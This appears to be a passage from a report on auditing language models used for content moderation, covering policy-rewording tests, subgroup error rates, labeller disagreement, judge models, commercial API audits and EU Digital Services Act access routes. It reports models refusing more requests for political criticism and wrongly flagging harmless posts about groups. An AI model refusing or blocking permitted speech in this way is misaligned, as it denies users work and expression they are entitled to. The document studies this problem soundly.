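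Malformed replies can matter as much as refusals. When Weng and colleagues counted only Gemini 3 Flash's valid replies, rewording the policy changed 7.6% of its verdicts beyond ordinary inconsistency. When they also counted every malformed reply to a reworded policy as a changed verdict, the figure was 26.6%. They published both figures, which give a range for the true effect.

An audit of the whole system should also record whether the platform removed each of these posts or left it up.

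### Results for groups and languages

A model that works badly for a few people can still score well on average. Badhe and Tiwari measure the false-positive rate separately for posts that mention protected groups.

Measuring results for subgroups, such as individual languages, requires a larger sample. If the 400 posts in the policy swap were split equally among five languages, each language would have only 80. A steerability of 75% in one language would then have a margin of error of about 9.5 percentage points, too wide to detect most differences between languages.

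Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. An auditor who compares eight groups in five languages makes 40 comparisons. Even if the model treated everyone alike, about two would look significant at the usual 5% level. The auditor should choose the most important comparisons in advance and repeat any surprising result on new posts.

Translated posts are convenient but may miss local slang and references. Alloula and colleagues instead used requests written in each language, and about half of the requests required local knowledge. In English, they also tested slang and events too recent for most of the models to have learned about. Adding a short explanation of the new term raised the models' average F1 by 0.06. An auditor can run a post with and without such an explanation to find out whether the model lacks information or has misapplied the policy.

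### When human labellers disagree

The human label is the least reliable part of the comparison when people disagree about it. At least three people should label each post without seeing the model's decision, and the auditor should keep every individual label. In the reclaimed-slur audit, Chance and Chang also kept a score for how divided the labellers were.

If the labellers disagree about a post, the problem may lie in the policy. They can discuss the post and propose an exemption or a clearer definition, which someone with authority over the rules must then approve. If the labellers agree but the model gives a different verdict, the auditor can look for a problem in the model or prompt.

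Weng and colleagues used records that people had labelled under both a strict and a lenient standard to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones. Ambiguous cases made up about 10% of one collection, so the researchers deliberately made them half of their sample. When the policy was reworded without changing its meaning, 18–43% of the verdicts that changed in their four main models were on clear cases, where human disagreement can't justify a change.

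For a policy swap, the auditor should use only posts on which people agree under both policies. The auditor should test disputed posts separately, and can compare how much the model agrees with people to how much people agree with each other.

### Judges from the same developer

Software can count changed verdicts, but a person or another model has to judge whether the verdicts were right. A judge model from the same developer may share the caution that the audit is meant to measure. In the example, it could accept as correct the model's 62 wrong flags on explicit stories for the adult site. If the judge shared all 85 of the model's errors under that site's policy, the model would score 100% instead of 79%.

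The developer also has a commercial interest in the result, which is a reason to have someone else choose the posts and publish the findings, even if the developer's model does some of the auditing.

A judge from another developer can catch some errors. When Weng and colleagues reworded policies, different models mostly changed their verdicts on different cases. For every pair of models, both changed their verdicts on fewer than a fifth of the cases where at least one did.

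That doesn't protect against a misreading that several companies' models share, like the one SpecEval found in a rule about emergency advice. People therefore need to label a sample of the verdicts, including some on which all the judges agree.

### Audits through commercial services

Outsiders can test a moderation service without seeing how it works by sending it text and recording its answers. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test of services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, plus Google's Perspective API. The researchers sent about five million queries in 2024, using four public collections of labelled text.

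Researchers calculated error rates for eight groups. On one partly machine-written collection, Google's text moderation service labelled 385 of 400 items about Jewish people as toxic, although half of them were harmless. The researchers also compared the scores of sentences that differed only in the name of a group. Replacing a majority term with "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. This method isolates the effect of the word better than comparing different posts does.

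The audit's results also depend heavily on the human labels. Two of the researchers reread about 2,000 of the services' apparent errors. In 7–12% of the cases where a service had supposedly missed hate speech, they thought the text was not hateful, and they were unsure about another 12–18%.

These error rates don't translate directly to a platform, because half of the text in each collection was hateful. On one collection of online comments, OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 17.1% of the non-hateful comments and missed 25.6% of the hateful ones, so about 81% of the comments it flagged were hateful. If the same error rates applied on a site where 2.7% of posts break the rules, about 11% of flagged posts would break them. Ordinary posts are probably easier to judge than these comments, but a platform still can't use the 81% figure to estimate its own wrongful removals.

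Such audits take time and money. Perspective accepted only one query a second, and finding out which words caused the errors took two weeks of continuous requests for some services. The researchers tested only English, and companies have since updated or retired some of the services. OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft did not document their model versions well enough for others to know exactly what the audit had tested.

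These services use their suppliers' categories, so an outsider can't run a policy swap on them. A swap is possible with general language models and guard models that accept a written policy. But unless a platform publishes its prompt, an outsider has to write one from its public rules, and a different wording could give different verdicts.

Outsiders can also run the writing test. In July 2026, Meta's Oversight Board published a study of ten commercial models from six providers. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions*, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% for countries that protect it better. The study counted refusals as results, but it measured what models would write, not how they would judge a user's post.

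### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act gives outsiders some information that they can't get by querying a model. When a platform removes or restricts a post, Article 17 requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must identify the law or platform rule that the post broke and disclose any use of automation in the decision. All but small platforms also send these statements to a public database.

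An auditor can use the database to count automated removals under each rule. But the entries don't include the posts, so the auditor can't check whether the verdicts were right. Platforms also don't send statements about posts they leave up, so the database can't show how many violations the platforms miss.

Except on small platforms, Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints and bars platforms from making those decisions solely by automated means. If the woman who posted the screenshot lives in the EU, a large platform can't let a second model alone reject her appeal. But the article doesn't specify how closely a person has to look at each case, so a platform might argue that light supervision of a model's decisions is enough.

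The Act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks of their services and, under Article 37, pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors can request internal data that outsiders don't have. But they check compliance with the Act, which doesn't require a policy-swap test or a comparison with a model developer's rules.

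*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two ways researchers can get data. Researchers vetted by regulators can request internal data under Article 40(4) to study risks to society and the company's efforts to reduce them. Under Article 40(12), other researchers, including those at non-profits, can get data that is publicly accessible on the service.

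#### The designation of ChatGPT

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is the first AI chatbot designated under the Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, so those duties have not yet produced any audits or data for researchers.

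The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it unclear whether it covers the rest of the chatbot, but they argue that it could, because the Act also requires companies to assess "related systems". If regulators accept that argument, researchers could request data on how OpenAI's output rules affect ordinary conversations.

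The designation probably doesn't cover the models that OpenAI supplies to other companies for moderation. Hartmann and colleagues describe the same gap at Google. The company has to give researchers access to data, but Jigsaw, its unit behind Perspective, does not. A platform can therefore have the Act's strictest duties while the supplier of its moderation model does not.

### The Oversight Board's inquiry

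On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into the use of language models in content moderation. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks the public how these systems should be tested and audited, when they should send posts to human reviewers, and how appeals should work. It also asks for research on images, video, audio, and languages for which models have little training data. The Board plans to publish guidance for all companies, not just Meta.

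The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's new moderation system, so it may be able to examine things that no outside researcher can. But it may not be free to publish everything it finds. Constantin (2026) notes in *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns* that Meta also funds the Board.

CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, sent the Board a submission that suggests what a test set should contain. It includes an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing outside Auschwitz, whose caption uses a juice box emoji as code for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A test that used only the words in the caption would miss the meaning.

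CyberWell also wants platforms to check usernames, comments and audio, and to enforce their rules equally on accounts with many followers. An auditor could test equal enforcement by submitting identical posts from large and small accounts. The test has to cover the whole platform because, even if the moderator model never receives follower counts, another part of the system may use them to decide what happens to a post.

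### Information that stays hidden

None of these routes usually gives the public a platform's full prompt, its exact model version or its supplier's filter settings. A platform can disclose in a statement of reasons that it used automation without naming the model. An outside test of the same model may use a different prompt from the platform's, and the platform may have different filters under its contract with the supplier.

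An outsider who finds a wrongful removal therefore can't tell whether the policy, the model or a filter caused it. A vetted researcher could request the missing records from a very large platform, but the Act lets the platform object if disclosure would expose trade secrets. The platform also may not have the supplier's filter settings.

Weng and colleagues propose that anyone who uses a model as a judge publish a "Judge Card" listing the model version, the audit date, the number of repeated runs, how unreadable answers were handled, and the results of rewording and loosening the policy. They also combine the results into a single score, but they chose the weights themselves, so the separate results are more useful.

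For moderation, the card should also report the version of the platform's policy and the share of posts that received no verdict. A platform that fears people would use its prompt to evade moderation could show the prompt only to an independent auditor, who would run the policy-swap test on the real system and publish the results.
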